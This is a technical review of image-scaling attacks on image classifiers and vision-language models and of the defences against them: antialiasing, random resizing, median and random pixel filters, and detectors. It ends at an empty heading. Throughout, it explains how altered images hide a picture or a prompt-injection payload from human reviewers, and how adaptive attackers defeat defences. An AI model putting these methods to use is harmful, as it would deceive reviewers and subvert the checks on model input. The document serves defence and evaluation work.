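In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how browsers display an altered image when they shrink it. They made a 672 by 224 pixel file that looked like a sheep but became a 224 by 224 pixel picture of a wolf when shrunk with OpenCV's bilinear resizer. They then built a web page that told the browser to draw the file at the smaller size, and opened it in Firefox, Edge, Internet Explorer, Chrome and Safari. The browsers did not all display the same picture. The tested versions date from 2018 or earlier, so the results don't show what any particular browser does in 2026.

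The researchers warned that two parties to a contract could open the same scanned document in different browsers and read different terms. Different screens could have a similar effect, because browsers can adjust the zoom automatically. Two reviewers using the same browser on different screens might therefore disagree about a file even though both accurately describe what they see.

Thumbnails are an unreliable check for hidden images. A small preview can reveal the hidden image if the browser samples the file the way the model's resizer does. A browser that averages more pixels shows the cover image, which doesn't tell the reviewer what a different resizer would produce. To see the image the model receives, a reviewer needs the output of the model's own resizer at the model's input size.

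An image with transparent areas can look different as a thumbnail and as a full picture, even on the same computer. According to Xia and Chen, the file browsers of Windows 10 and macOS show thumbnails on a white background, while the programs that open the full picture use a grey one. An altered image designed for a white background can therefore look clean in the folder but show traces of the hidden image when the reviewer opens it.

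Some software for working with models also displays only the reviewer view. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that Google's Vertex AI Studio, a tool for developers, showed users the full-size image while the model received the shrunken one. Even a careful user checking the picture there would have missed the hidden image.

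## Laboratory tests of resizing that averages every pixel

A reviewer who overlooks an altered image does no harm if the model still receives the cover image. According to signal-processing theory, a resizer that uses every original pixel should produce something close to the cover image. Two studies tested this in 2020. Lohn took images made for a resizer that skips pixels and shrank them with antialiasing instead. Quiring and colleagues designed altered images to get past resizers that use every pixel.

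### The same altered images, with and without antialiasing

Lohn picked 1,000 photographs at random from ImageNet. Each served once as a 2,000 by 2,000 pixel cover image and once as a 299 by 299 pixel hidden image, always paired with a different photograph. Lohn made the altered images for TensorFlow's default bilinear resizer, then shrank them once with the default settings and once with antialiasing turned on. Two standard classifiers labelled the results, Inception V3, which takes 299 by 299 pixel images, and VGG16, which takes 224 by 224.

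The table gives the share of images for which the classifier's first answer matched the cover image or the hidden image. Clean images contain no hidden picture, so their "hidden" columns show how often a match occurs by chance.

| Images and resizing | Inception V3: cover | Inception V3: hidden | VGG16: cover | VGG16: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, default | 86.9% | 0.2% | 71.3% | 0.1% |
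| Altered, default | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Clean, antialiased | 85.0% | 0.2% | 69.0% | 0.1% |
| Altered, antialiased | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

With the default settings, Inception V3 recognised the hidden pictures as reliably as it recognises ordinary photographs, and it almost never gave the cover image's label. With antialiasing, it labelled the cover correctly for 82.1% of the altered images, and its labels matched the hidden pictures only at chance level.

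A rough calculation explains the reversal. The altered pixels make up about 9% of the image, and an antialiased resizer gives them about 9% of the total weight, so the model receives a mixture of roughly 91% cover image and 9% hidden image. The hidden image's small share probably explains why accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower on the altered images than on clean images shrunk the same way, a difference of 29 photographs in 1,000.

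Lohn tested only one scaling ratio, and more of the alteration should remain after averaging as the ratio falls. In images made to target a bilinear resizer, the share of pixels altered is at most 4 divided by the square of the ratio. That limit is 4% at a ratio of 10, 16% at a ratio of 5 and 44% at a ratio of 3. Averaging therefore removes the alterations least effectively at low ratios, where people also find the altered images easier to spot.

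Even without antialiasing, VGG16 almost never recognised the hidden picture, because the images were made for a different input size, but its accuracy on the cover image fell from 71.3% to 34.3%. At 224 by 224, the resizer takes samples 8.9 pixels apart, while the altered pixels lie in small clusters 6.7 pixels apart. Samples and clusters line up about once every 27 pixels in each direction, so roughly one new pixel in nine comes almost entirely from the hidden picture. The antialiased copies contain a similar amount of the hidden picture, but it is spread evenly and faintly across the image, and VGG16 labelled 67.7% of them correctly.

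Using an input size the attacker doesn't expect is a poor substitute for antialiasing, because one file can target several sizes. Lohn made a picture of a sloth that became a shark when resized to 299 by 299 pixels and a boat at 224 by 224. An attacker can also make a contentious picture that becomes harmless when resized, so that an automated filter lets the file through. Antialiasing should counter this too, because the filter then receives mostly what people see.

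All of these images were made for TensorFlow's default resizer, and Lohn did not try to design any for the antialiased one. The results therefore show that antialiasing neutralises existing altered images, but not how well it works against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs images to defeat it.

### Attackers who know about the averaging

Quiring and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the resizer, the target size and the defence, and could choose both the visible picture and the hidden one. They counted an attack as successful if any of the five most likely labels for the shrunken image matched any of the five for the hidden image. This lenient standard would tend to overstate the attacker's success.

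The first target was Pillow, whose windows widen with the scaling ratio. In the ordinary attack, the hidden picture had appeared after Pillow's bilinear resizing in 87% of cases, though participants always spotted it at full size. To limit the damage to the cover image, the adaptive version let two original pixels for each new pixel take any value and the others change by at most 10 of the 255 brightness levels. The researchers tried this on 120 pairs of pictures per method, at ratios between 4 and 5. It never worked against bilinear resizing. It worked once against bicubic (0.83%), and that image showed obvious traces of the hidden picture.

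In most cases no combination of pixel values satisfied the limits. At a ratio of 4.5, the two heaviest pixels in a row of Pillow's bilinear window carry about 40% of the weight. Changing both from mid-grey to white raises the result by about 50 levels, and the small changes to the other pixels add about 6. Two unrelated photographs often differ by much more than that. Neighbouring windows also overlap, which makes a solution even harder.

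Zero successes in 120 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.5%. The test also covered only one limit on the changes and a narrow range of ratios. A looser limit might allow some successes on a few favourable pairs.

Area resizing needed a different attack, because the standard one works on rows and columns separately. The researchers tried two strategies: spreading a small change over every pixel in a block, and drastically changing as few pixels as possible. Both delivered the hidden picture to the model in every case, but they largely overwrote the cover image and left parts of the hidden picture visible in every altered image.

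The researchers again measured the damage with PSNR, where a score below 15 decibels counts as a failed attack. Spreading the change gave an average of 8.6 decibels, or a typical difference of about 95 brightness levels per pixel. Concentrating the change gave 6.7 decibels, or about 118 levels, and the attacker usually had to change around half of the pixels. A few images needed only 28%, but the cover image was unrecognisable even in the five with the fewest changes.

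The first strategy already comes close to the smallest total squared change that gives each block the required average, so another method could not do much better on the same pairs. Reducing the change much further would require a better choice of pictures.

Quiring and colleagues also searched for the cover image that most resembled each hidden image after shrinking, and kept the 100 closest pairs. The average rose to 16 decibels for the spread-out change and 12 for the concentrated one, which correspond to typical differences of about 40 and 64 levels. The 16-decibel average is slightly above their threshold for failure, but they still judged the attack a failure because they could see the hidden picture in every image. They relied on their own inspection and did not run a test with participants. An attacker with a very large collection of pictures could find closer matches.

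This result is least informative about pictures that already resemble each other, such as two portraits against the same plain background, because the attacker has fewer differences to hide from a reviewer.

Area resizing makes an unwanted picture visible in both the full-size file and the resized copy, so a person or program that checks the full-size file has a fair chance of rejecting it. It does not itself keep the picture from the model, and it gives no protection against content whose coarse shapes survive averaging, such as large, soft-edged text.

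### Traces, blur and running time

Averaging keeps the altered pixels in the calculation but reduces their influence. Quiring and colleagues found that the traces left by area resizing and by Pillow were too weak to make the classifier choose the hidden picture's label, but they sometimes made it miss the correct label. An attacker who wants any wrong answer could therefore still have some success, so the researchers also developed filters that replace the suspect pixels before shrinking.

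In Lohn's test, antialiasing slightly reduced accuracy on clean photographs. Inception V3's first answer was right about two percentage points less often, but the share of images with the right label among its five most likely answers fell only from 97.5% to 97.1%, so in most of the new errors the right label was still in the top five. For VGG16, that share fell from 88.4% to 86.7%, which accounts for most of its drop in first-answer accuracy, so the right label usually fell out of the top five as well.

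Lohn's figures may overstate how much accuracy antialiasing loses on large photographs. Most ImageNet pictures are only about 500 pixels across, so they contain little fine detail that could turn into false patterns when shrunk to 299 pixels. The test therefore measured the effect of antialiasing's blur but hardly any of its usual benefit. A sharp phone photograph shrunk tenfold has much more such detail, and smoothing might even improve accuracy there.

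Operators who find plain averaging too crude can choose other methods that also use every pixel. Pillow's *Concepts* guide rates each method with stars for shrinking quality and for speed. Its "box" filter, which weights all the pixels in a block equally, gets one star for quality and four for speed. Bicubic gets three and two, Lanczos gets four and one, and nearest-neighbour gets none and five. Equal weighting makes box the simplest of these methods to reason about, while the bicubic version held up almost completely in the one adaptive test described above.

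How much the extra time matters depends on what else the system has to do. Quiring and colleagues timed the steps on 2,000 images using an ordinary server processor. Their pixel-replacing filters, like area resizing, were slower than nearest-neighbour, but took a little over a tenth as long as one pass through VGG19, a larger relative of VGG16.

Antialiased resizing can now also run on graphics processors. *Image processors*, a 2026 guide from Hugging Face, whose Transformers library runs many openly available models, describes an image preparation routine built on torchvision, PyTorch's image package. For batches of images already in PyTorch's format, it is up to 33 times as fast as the routine that relies on Pillow. This figure compares complete routines, so it does not isolate the time antialiasing takes, but it does suggest that a service with graphics processors has little reason to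 skip pixels to save time.

### Library defaults in 2026

Whether these laboratory results help a real system depends partly on its software's default settings. In 2020, Lohn listed OpenCV and TensorFlow as vulnerable by default, while scikit-image, another Python image library, had antialiasing turned on. Those defaults have not changed. Keras' *Resizing layer* and *ImageConverter layer*, which resize images for neural networks, also leave antialiasing off by default. JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, turns it on by default.

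| Software | Default method | Uses every pixel when shrinking a large image? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, `resize` | Bilinear | No |
| TensorFlow, `tf.image.resize` | Bilinear | No, antialiasing is off |
| Keras, `Resizing` and `ImageConverter` | Bilinear | No, antialiasing is off |
| Pillow, `resize` | Bicubic for full-colour images | Yes, but not for palette images |
| PyTorch, torchvision `Resize` | Bilinear | Yes, since version 0.17 |
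| Hugging Face, torchvision-based processors | Bilinear unless the model's settings differ | Yes |
| JAX, `jax.image.resize` | None, the programmer must choose | Yes, unless the choice is nearest-neighbour |

PyTorch's documentation gives consistency, not security, as the reason for its change, but systems that upgraded became safer anyway.

Pillow's default does not apply to images that store a palette of up to 256 colours and give each pixel a number referring to one of them, as GIFs and many small PNGs do. According to *Image resize*, a tutorial on the library, Pillow always shrinks these images with nearest-neighbour, even if the programmer asks for another method. If a 2,000-pixel palette image shrinks to 299 pixels this way, only 2.2% of its pixels affect the result. Whoever uploads a file chooses its format, so the software should convert every image to full colour before resizing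 it, as the example code in Hugging Face's guide does.

The tutorial also lists nearest-neighbour as the default for 16-bit greyscale images, at least in the version it covers. Programmers can override this default by naming a method explicitly, so the choice doesn't depend on the version.

A model's own settings can also override the library's default. Hugging Face stores each model's preparation settings in a file that comes with the model. If that file selects nearest-neighbour, the antialiasing option has no effect. Keras lets developers build resizing into the model as a layer, so a check of only the surrounding code could miss it.

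In TensorFlow and Keras, a single argument turns on antialiasing, which is off by default. In OpenCV, the programmer must select the area method by name. Anyone who changes the resizer of a model already in use should measure its accuracy again, because the model was trained on images resized the old way.

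## Laboratory tests of randomised resizing and pixel repair

An operator cannot always switch to a resizer that averages every pixel. The model may have been trained on images from another resizer, or the shrinking may happen in software outside the operator's control. Averaging also leaves traces that can make the classifier choose the wrong label. Researchers have proposed steps that run just before an ordinary resizer, which skips pixels. Some make the shrinking random, so that an attacker cannot know which pixels the resizer will use. Others find the pixels it will use and replace them with values from the surrounding pixels.

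### Random rows and random sizes

Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2019 deleting random rows or columns from an image before resizing it. The hidden picture sits in pixels that line up with the resizer's grid, and deleting rows moves the rest of the image off that grid. They did not test the idea, and warned that the rows must be chosen carefully to keep the image usable.

A short calculation shows how many rows this takes. Each deleted row moves everything below it up by one, but the shorter image also brings the resizer's windows closer together, and the two effects largely cancel. If the software deletes k random rows, the typical mismatch at a fraction f of the way down the picture is about

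√(k × f × (1 − f)) rows

Deleting one row from a 2,000-pixel image shifts each window by at most one row, so much of the hidden picture may stay in place. Deleting 100 rows typically misaligns the windows halfway down by 5 rows, and only the outermost strips stay aligned.

The software also has to delete both rows and columns. With a bilinear kernel and a scaling ratio of 6.7, about three windows in ten land on altered rows by chance. If the columns still line up, strips of the hidden picture appear in the resized image. If both directions are scrambled, about one pixel in eleven in the resized image comes from the hidden picture, scattered as specks. These specks can still cause errors, as they did for VGG16 at the mismatched size in Lohn's test.

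Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed another defence against adversarial examples, resizing images at random, in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. For a classifier that normally takes 299 by 299 pixels, their software resizes each image to between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then adds black borders of random width to bring it to 331 by 331. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Together with a model trained on adversarial examples, the method scored 0.924 and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. The same kind of training without the random step scored 0.773 and came 56th.

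Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then attacked the method with full knowledge of how it worked. Under the strongest attack that Xie and colleagues had tried, the classifier still correctly labelled 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. Athalye and colleagues designed each change to work on average over the random sizes and borders, which reduced accuracy to 0.0%. They changed no colour value by more than about 8 of 255 levels, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

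An attack on so many random choices can be feasible, although Xie and colleagues had dismissed it as computationally impossible. The attacker does not have to try them all, because a change that works for a modest sample of the choices usually works for the others too. For this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an exponentially large set of random choices may not make a defence exponentially harder to beat. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks also defeated three defences, one of which crops and rescales images at random.

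Random resizing would let the hidden picture in an image-scaling attack through intact in about one upload in 32, because one of the 32 possible sizes is 299, the size an attacker would expect. If a service lets someone submit the same file 32 times, the chance that at least one copy gets through is about 64%. Leaving 299 out of the range would not help for long, because the attacker could aim at one of the remaining sizes, and Lohn's three-way picture showed that one file can target several. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues more generally that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to someone who keeps trying.

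### Replacing the pixels that count

In 2020, Quiring and colleagues instead proposed repairing the image before resizing. Once an operator has fixed the resizer and the input size, software can list every pixel of the original that the resizer will use, such as the four C pixels in the 4×4 example. The attack hides its picture in these pixels, so the software replaces their values with estimates based on pixels that the resizer ignores. The resizer then runs as usual.

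The selective median filter makes this estimate as follows:

1. It places a window around each used pixel, twice the scaling ratio (2β) wide and high.
2. It leaves out any other used pixels inside the window, since an attacker may have changed those as well.
3. It sorts the remaining values and puts the middle one in place of the used pixel.

In the 4×4 example, the twelve ignored pixels are white, so each black C pixel becomes white and the model receives the white square that the reviewer sees. The median works well here because a few extreme values hardly change it. To force it to an arbitrary value, an attacker has to change about half the pixels in the window on average. The windows overlap, so a change made for one used pixel also affects its neighbours.

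The selective random filter uses the same windows and exclusions but copies one randomly chosen pixel instead of sorting the window's pixels. It is much faster but leaves the picture grainier, since neighbouring values may come from several pixels apart. When nearest-neighbour resizing shrinks an image from 2,000 to 299 pixels a side, each window holds about 179 pixels. The median filter reads about 16 million values, four times the number of pixels in the image, while the random filter reads only 89,401. The median filter's work per used pixel grows with the square of the scaling ratio, while the random filter's stays the same regardless of the ratio.

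The earlier timings still show that both filters are fast compared with the classifier. The published times appear on a chart with a logarithmic scale, so they are too imprecise to compare the two filters more closely.

Both filters need a correct list of the pixels that the resizer uses. If a library update changes where the resizer places its windows, or another program shrinks the image first, the filter repairs the wrong pixels. The filters also need some pixels that the resizer ignores. A bilinear kernel uses every pixel at a scaling ratio of 2 or less, and a bicubic kernel does so at 4 or less. At those ratios, the filter has no untouched neighbours to copy from unless it treats only the most heavily weighted pixels as used.

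### How well the filters restored the picture

Quiring and colleagues used their 600 pairs of photographs to make altered images for seven resizers. They ran the filters on those that had succeeded, meaning that VGG19 gave the hidden picture's label and the file still resembled its cover. With either filter, VGG19 no longer gave the hidden label for any of these images.

The next table gives the share of images for which the classifier returned the original picture's label after filtering. The "clean" columns cover unaltered photographs, where any shortfall from 100% is due to errors caused by the defence.

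| Resizer | Median filter: altered | Median filter: clean | Random filter: altered | Random filter: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV nearest-neighbour | 99.6% | 99.0% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 100.0% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 100.0% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| TensorFlow nearest-neighbour | 99.6% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 100.0% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
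| TensorFlow bicubic | 100.0% | 99.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 100.0% | 99.6% | 88.1% | 90.4% |

The median filter loses about 1% of clean images, while the random filter loses between 2% and 11%, depending on the resizer that follows it. These differences are consistent with how much of the filter's random variation each resizer lets through. Nearest-neighbour passes each random pick straight to the model. When a bilinear window falls midway between pixels, it averages four picks equally and lets through only a quarter of their variance. A bicubic window in the same position lets through about 40%, because its weights are less even. Bilinear resizing is therefore the better choice for an operator who needs the random filter's speed.

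The clean-image figures may be higher than ordinary accuracy would be. If the researchers used the same lenient top-five rule for clean images as for attacks, some images whose first label changed would still count as restored.

Photographs of animals and objects are also an easy case for a median filter, which can erase thin strokes of text. If a document scan shrinks from 3,000 pixels to 1,000, each window is 6 pixels wide. A pen stroke 2 pixels wide fills a third of the window, so the median is the white of the paper and the stroke disappears from the model view. Plain averaging would turn the stroke grey. The researchers did not test documents, so anyone using the median filter on scans or screenshots should check small text first.

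### Attackers who know about the filters

An adaptive attacker must also alter the neighbouring pixels so that the filter's estimate matches the value the hidden picture needs. Quiring and colleagues varied how much of each window the attacker could change. Against the median filter, the attack became effective only at around 40%. Some images produced the hidden label with 20% of each window changed, but they visibly mixed the two pictures. The attack needed even larger changes against the random filter. As reported earlier, people spotted images altered to get past the median filter in the vast majority of cases.

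The researchers proved that their attack on the median uses the smallest possible changes if the windows do not overlap. The real windows do overlap, and an attacker might in principle exploit that, so the proof strongly suggests but does not guarantee that smaller changes would fail. They also pointed out that the effort depends on the pair of pictures, because the attacker has to move the median from its current value to the target value. A few small changes are enough if the two values are close, but in two unrelated photographs they are mostly far apart.

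Some detectors reuse these filters, and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that these detectors therefore resist adaptive attackers as the filters do. *Adversarial RAW* (2022), however, considers median and averaging filters against an attack that alters a camera's raw sensor data, and calls for more reliable defences.

### An attacker who wants only a small change

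In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Yue Gao, Ilia Shumailov and Kassem Fawaz studied an attacker who wants a wrong label and uses the resizer to conceal a small adversarial change rather than a whole hidden picture. If the resizer skips most of the image's pixels, a change confined to the pixels it uses reaches the classifier at full strength while adding little to the file that a reviewer sees.

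The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 672 by 672 pixels. OpenCV's bilinear method shrank them to 224 by 224 for ResNet-50, a standard classifier. The attacker could submit images and see the resulting label, but knew nothing else about the classifier. The researchers also attacked the classifier directly with images that needed no resizing. If a defence fully removes the weakness that resizing introduces, an attack on the whole system should do no better than this direct attack.

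The tests used two published attack methods, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's label while keeping the total change to the image under a limit. Spread evenly over the image, that limit is about two thirds of one brightness level per colour value. The table gives the results after 20,000 submissions per image.

| What the attacker faced | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
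|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, no resizing | 53.0% | 51.6% |
| Unprotected resizer | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Median filter, attack not adjusted to it | 34.0% | 34.4% |
| Median filter, attack adjusted to it | 67.0% | 59.4% |

The unprotected resizer raised HopSkipJump's success rate from 53% to 90%. The median filter lowered it to 67% when the attack took the filter into account, and to below 53% when the attack ignored it. A defender who ran only the second test would have wrongly concluded that the filter made the classifier safer than it is without any resizing.

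The median filter falls short against adversarial changes because they need only small shifts in brightness. To move a window's median by three brightness levels, an attacker only has to change the pixels whose values already lie within those three levels, none of them by more than three. Hiding a whole picture is harder because it requires large shifts nearly everywhere. Turning a white area black, for example, means drastically changing about half the pixels in each window.

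Gao and colleagues tested five defences, and only the selective random filter removed the attacker's advantage. The other four were a median filter and three detectors that failed to separate altered images from ordinary ones when the changes were small enough. With the selective random filter in place, even an attacker with full access to the classifier gained nothing from the resizing step. The same was true when images were resized with OpenCV's area method or Pillow's bilinear method. In all three cases, the classifier remained as vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples as before.

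Larger uploads made the attack more successful, as they do with hidden pictures. In a second experiment, a classifier judged whether a person in a photograph had their mouth slightly open. With a looser limit on how much the image could be changed and 20,000 submissions, the direct attack succeeded on 18.3% of the faces. Attacking through an unprotected resizer raised the success rate to 86.2% at a scaling ratio of 3 and to 100% at a ratio of 5. An operator who has to keep a pixel-skipping resizer can therefore reduce this risk by limiting the dimensions of uploads.

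The researchers also attacked Tencent's commercial image-analysis service, which earlier work had found to use OpenCV's bilinear resizing. They counted an attack as successful if the service's score for the correct label fell from above 50% to below 10% without exceeding a set limit on changes to the image. After 3,000 submissions per image, costing $1.18, the attack that exploited resizing succeeded on 51.7% of images, compared with 21.8% for one that did not.

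The researchers describe a test of 100 photographs, but the published percentages are consistent with samples of 58 images for the first attack and 55 for the second, probably because they kept only photographs that the service had originally scored above 50%. With so few images, the true rates could be from about 39% to 64% for the first attack and from about 13% to 34% for the second. These ranges do not overlap, so the advantage was real, but the experiment dates from 2022 or earlier and doesn't show how the service is set up today.

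Gao and colleagues recommend using resizers that are robust by design instead of add-on filters. They acknowledge that switching can mean changing libraries, losing some performance or retraining the model, and Quiring and colleagues offered their filters for those situations. The two groups disagree mostly about which threat to defend against. The median filter still stops a hidden photograph from replacing the cover image, and does the least damage to clean pictures. An operator who also worries about small adversarial changes would do better with area resizing or Pillow's wider windows, or with the random filter if the resizer cannot change.

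### When a random choice amounts to an average

Gao and colleagues explained the random filter's success by calculating its average effect. The filter is equally likely to pick any pixel in the window, so following it with any ordinary resizer gives every pixel the same weight on average, as area resizing does directly.

If 30% of the pixels in every window carry the hidden picture, about 30% of the repaired pixels will show it in every run, whichever ones the filter picks. An attacker therefore does not have to guess the filter's choices, but the hidden picture cannot dominate the model view without also dominating what the reviewer sees, however many combinations of pixels the filter could pick. Quiring and colleagues had explained the defence differently. For a scaling ratio of 5 and a model view of 200 by 200 pixels, they counted 4 million possible choices (40,000 used pixels with about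 100 candidates each) and described these as combinations that an attacker would have to guess from.

Resubmitting a file is more likely to help an attacker against random resizing than against the random filter. Resizing picks one random size for the whole image, so a single lucky draw can show the model the entire hidden picture. The filter makes tens of thousands of independent choices per image, and their effects average out, so resubmission changes little unless the image is near the border between two labels.

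The random filter's advantages over plain averaging are speed and compatibility with an existing resizer, but it adds grain. Where there is time for area resizing, it gives the same equal weighting without the grain. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly found that defences in general rarely benefit from added randomness unless there is a principled reason for it.

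Equal weighting on average also means that anything that survives averaging survives the random filter. Two experiments from 2026 show how much this matters. They compare random defences on two very different kinds of harmful image, using vision-language models. Neither used image-scaling attacks, so they do not update the results from 2020.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes faint adversarial changes to images that made models answer a question other than the one the user asked. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on everyday photographs in 90% to 100% of cases on five open models. Xie and colleagues' approach of random resizing and padding cut this to between 5% and 25%. On two other image collections, up to 39% of the attacks still worked despite this defence.

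A defence that blanks out random parts of several copies of the image and combines the model's answers worked much better, keeping the attack's success rate below 10% on all three collections. The attack succeeded more often against resizing partly because its designers had already made the images robust to changes of scale. They had not prepared the images for masking, so an adaptive attacker might do better against it. Masking also takes more computation, since the model has to run once for every copy.

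In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested similar masking on their scale-dependent text. Majority voting over five masked copies left the success rate at 68%, the same as with no defence, and a 3-by-3 median filter left it at 67%. Masking breaks up the precise pattern of small values that adversarial changes rely on, but a model can still read the text's broad shapes when parts of the image are missing. The median result is weaker evidence about the filter from 2020, which would use a window of 16 by 16 pixels at this scaling ratio and might erase some of the letters, along with legitimate small print.

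Randomness also makes a defence harder to test, because one run shows only one of its possible outcomes. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to first confirm that the attack works with the random choice fixed. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty, and a low success rate with randomness switched on is not evidence that the defence works. Once the attack works, evaluators can restore the randomness gradually and measure how far the success rate falls over many runs.

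Random steps also make human review harder. A reviewer can rerun a fixed resizer and see exactly what the model received, but rerunning a random step produces a different array. Under the random filter the two versions differ only in grain, but under a random size the reviewer might see the cover image when the model had received the hidden one. An operator who uses any random step should therefore save the array sent to the model, or the random seed that produced it, so that a reviewer can check what the model received.

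## Laboratory tests of automatic detectors

An operator who saves the array sent to the model can also have software check it. An automatic detector runs the model's own resizer on a file, compares the resulting model view with the full-size image, and flags the file if the two differ too much. A clean photograph of a sheep still shows a sheep at 224 by 224 pixels, only with less detail. It is hard to measure disagreement in a way that tolerates this lost detail but not a new picture. ScaleGuard, by Zhao and colleagues, applies the same idea to text, looking for words that appear only at small sizes.

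The detector has to copy the model's resizing exactly, because a hidden image may appear at only one size. When Lohn shrank a sloth picture with a hidden shark to one pixel above or below the intended size of 299 pixels, traces of the shark remained only in the corners. At some larger sizes there might be no traces. Someone who publishes an image collection without knowing which models will use it therefore has to repeat the check for every likely input size and resizer.

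### Comparing brightness counts

Xiao and colleagues proposed the first two detectors in 2019. Both enlarge the model view to the file's original size, convert the two pictures to grey, and reduce each to a list of 256 numbers, one per brightness level. In the colour histogram, each number is a count of the pixels at that level. In colour scattering, it is the average distance of those pixels from the centre of the image. The detector then compares the two lists, a and b:

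similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Histogram similarity is 1 if two images have the same proportion of pixels at each brightness level and 0 if they have no brightness level in common. In one example, it was 0.96 for a clean photograph and 0.50 for an altered one. The researchers made three altered images from each of 935 photographs, one hiding a wolf, one a human face and one a cat. Clean photographs generally had higher similarities on both measures, but the researchers did not set a threshold, so the test produced no detection or false-alarm rates.

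Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested the histogram and colour-scattering detectors with each threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of clean images. When the hidden images contained a second picture blended in at 30% opacity, the histogram caught 94.5% of the altered images and colour scattering caught 48.2%. Neither detector worked when the hidden image differed from the cover only by a small black square in one corner. The test images were 32-pixel thumbnails enlarged to 256 pixels. They contain little fine detail for resizing to destroy, so altered images may stand out more among them than among real photographs.

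Both lists discard most of the information about where things are in an image. A picture with a black upper half and a white lower half has the same histogram and scattering list as its upside-down version. Quiring and Rieck exploited this by making altered images whose hidden and cover pictures had similar brightness distributions, which considerably reduced detection by both methods. Pairs with similar tones work best, so an attacker who can choose among many pictures has an advantage.

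### Shrinking, enlarging and subtracting

Comparing the file with the enlarged model view pixel by pixel avoids this weakness. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used the mean squared difference, which is the average of the squared brightness differences. Its threshold was about 1,715, equivalent to a typical difference of 41 of the 255 brightness levels, while clean photographs averaged about 219, or 15 levels. It also tested the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in corresponding parts of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

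Their second detector applies a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest one in its neighbourhood, and measures how much the picture changes. On altered images, the filter tended to reveal the hidden picture. The third detector counts bright spots in the image's frequency spectrum, a map of how strongly the picture contains waves of each frequency. Clean images usually had one spot, in the middle, so the detector flags any image with two or more.

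An operator rarely has a supply of real altered images for choosing thresholds. Kim and colleagues therefore also set them from clean images alone, at the point where 1% of those images would be flagged. They used one photo collection to set the thresholds and another, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered images, to test them:

| Detector, thresholds from clean images | Clean images flagged | Altered images missed | Time per image |
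|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink, enlarge, compare (mean squared difference) | 1.0% | 0.0% | 11 ms |
| Minimum filter (SSIM) | 1.0% | 0.6% | 174 ms |
| Count of bright spots in the spectrum | 1.7% | 0.3% | 3 ms |
| Majority vote of the three methods | 0.1% | 0.2% | not given |

The times are for an ordinary desktop computer. The spot counter's error rates are less certain than they look, because the pattern was reversed on the images used to develop it, with 0.7% false alarms and 1.8% misses. The majority vote's accuracy drops from 99.8% to 98.5% for the same setting in the published version, *Decamouflage* (2021).

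Some of the altered images that the detectors missed also failed as attacks. When Kim and colleagues submitted examples to the image services of Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, the services did not recognise most of them as the hidden picture. An altered image that resembles its cover closely enough to pass the detector may have lost much of its hidden content.

Kim and colleagues advised against PSNR, the decibel score used in earlier tests, because it failed to separate clean from altered images in their experiments. But PSNR is calculated from the mean squared difference alone, so every threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other (a mean squared difference of 1,715 corresponds to 15.8 decibels). If the mean squared difference separates the images, PSNR must too. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck suspect that a numerical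 overflow bug caused Kim and colleagues' result. Their own test found no difference between the two measures.

### Looking for the grid

Because the defender knows the spacing of the grid of altered pixels in advance, Quiring, Müller and Rieck could predict where peaks should appear in the frequency spectrum. If an image shrinks by a ratio β, the changes repeat every β pixels, so the corresponding wave completes one cycle for each pixel of the model view. Sharp specks also produce waves at multiples of that frequency. Measured from the centre of the spectrum, the peaks therefore lie at

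(k₁ × m′, k₂ × n′)

where m′ and n′ are the height and width of the model view, and k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers from −β/2 to β/2. For an image shrunk from 2,000 pixels a side to 299, the peaks are at 0, 299, 598 and 897 cycles in each direction. Leaving out the centre, where every image has a peak, there are 48 places to check.

They built two detectors on this prediction. *Peak spectrum* averages the strength of the waves in a small window around each expected position and ranks that average against the whole spectrum. A very high rank is suspicious. *Peak distance* divides the spectrum into one tile per expected position, finds the strongest wave in each tile, and measures its distance from the expected position. A small average distance is suspicious.

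Knowing the positions of the peaks matters because ordinary photographs have peaks too. A car's radiator grille, for instance, is a regular pattern, but its spacing seldom matches the resizer's. Kim and colleagues' spot counter ignores position, and it detected nothing in the 2023 test. Quiring, Müller and Rieck attribute this to natural peaks, but those would cause false alarms, and the published false-alarm rate was zero. A version with an adjusted threshold did better but still lagged well behind.

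Their remaining detectors reuse the pixel-repair filters from 2020. The software repairs a copy of the file with the selective median or random filter, then compares the copy with the original. A clean photograph barely changes, but an altered one loses its hidden picture. To detect small hidden changes, the software divides both images into overlapping patches and looks for a patch where they differ much more than in the rest.

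### Whole pictures and small regions

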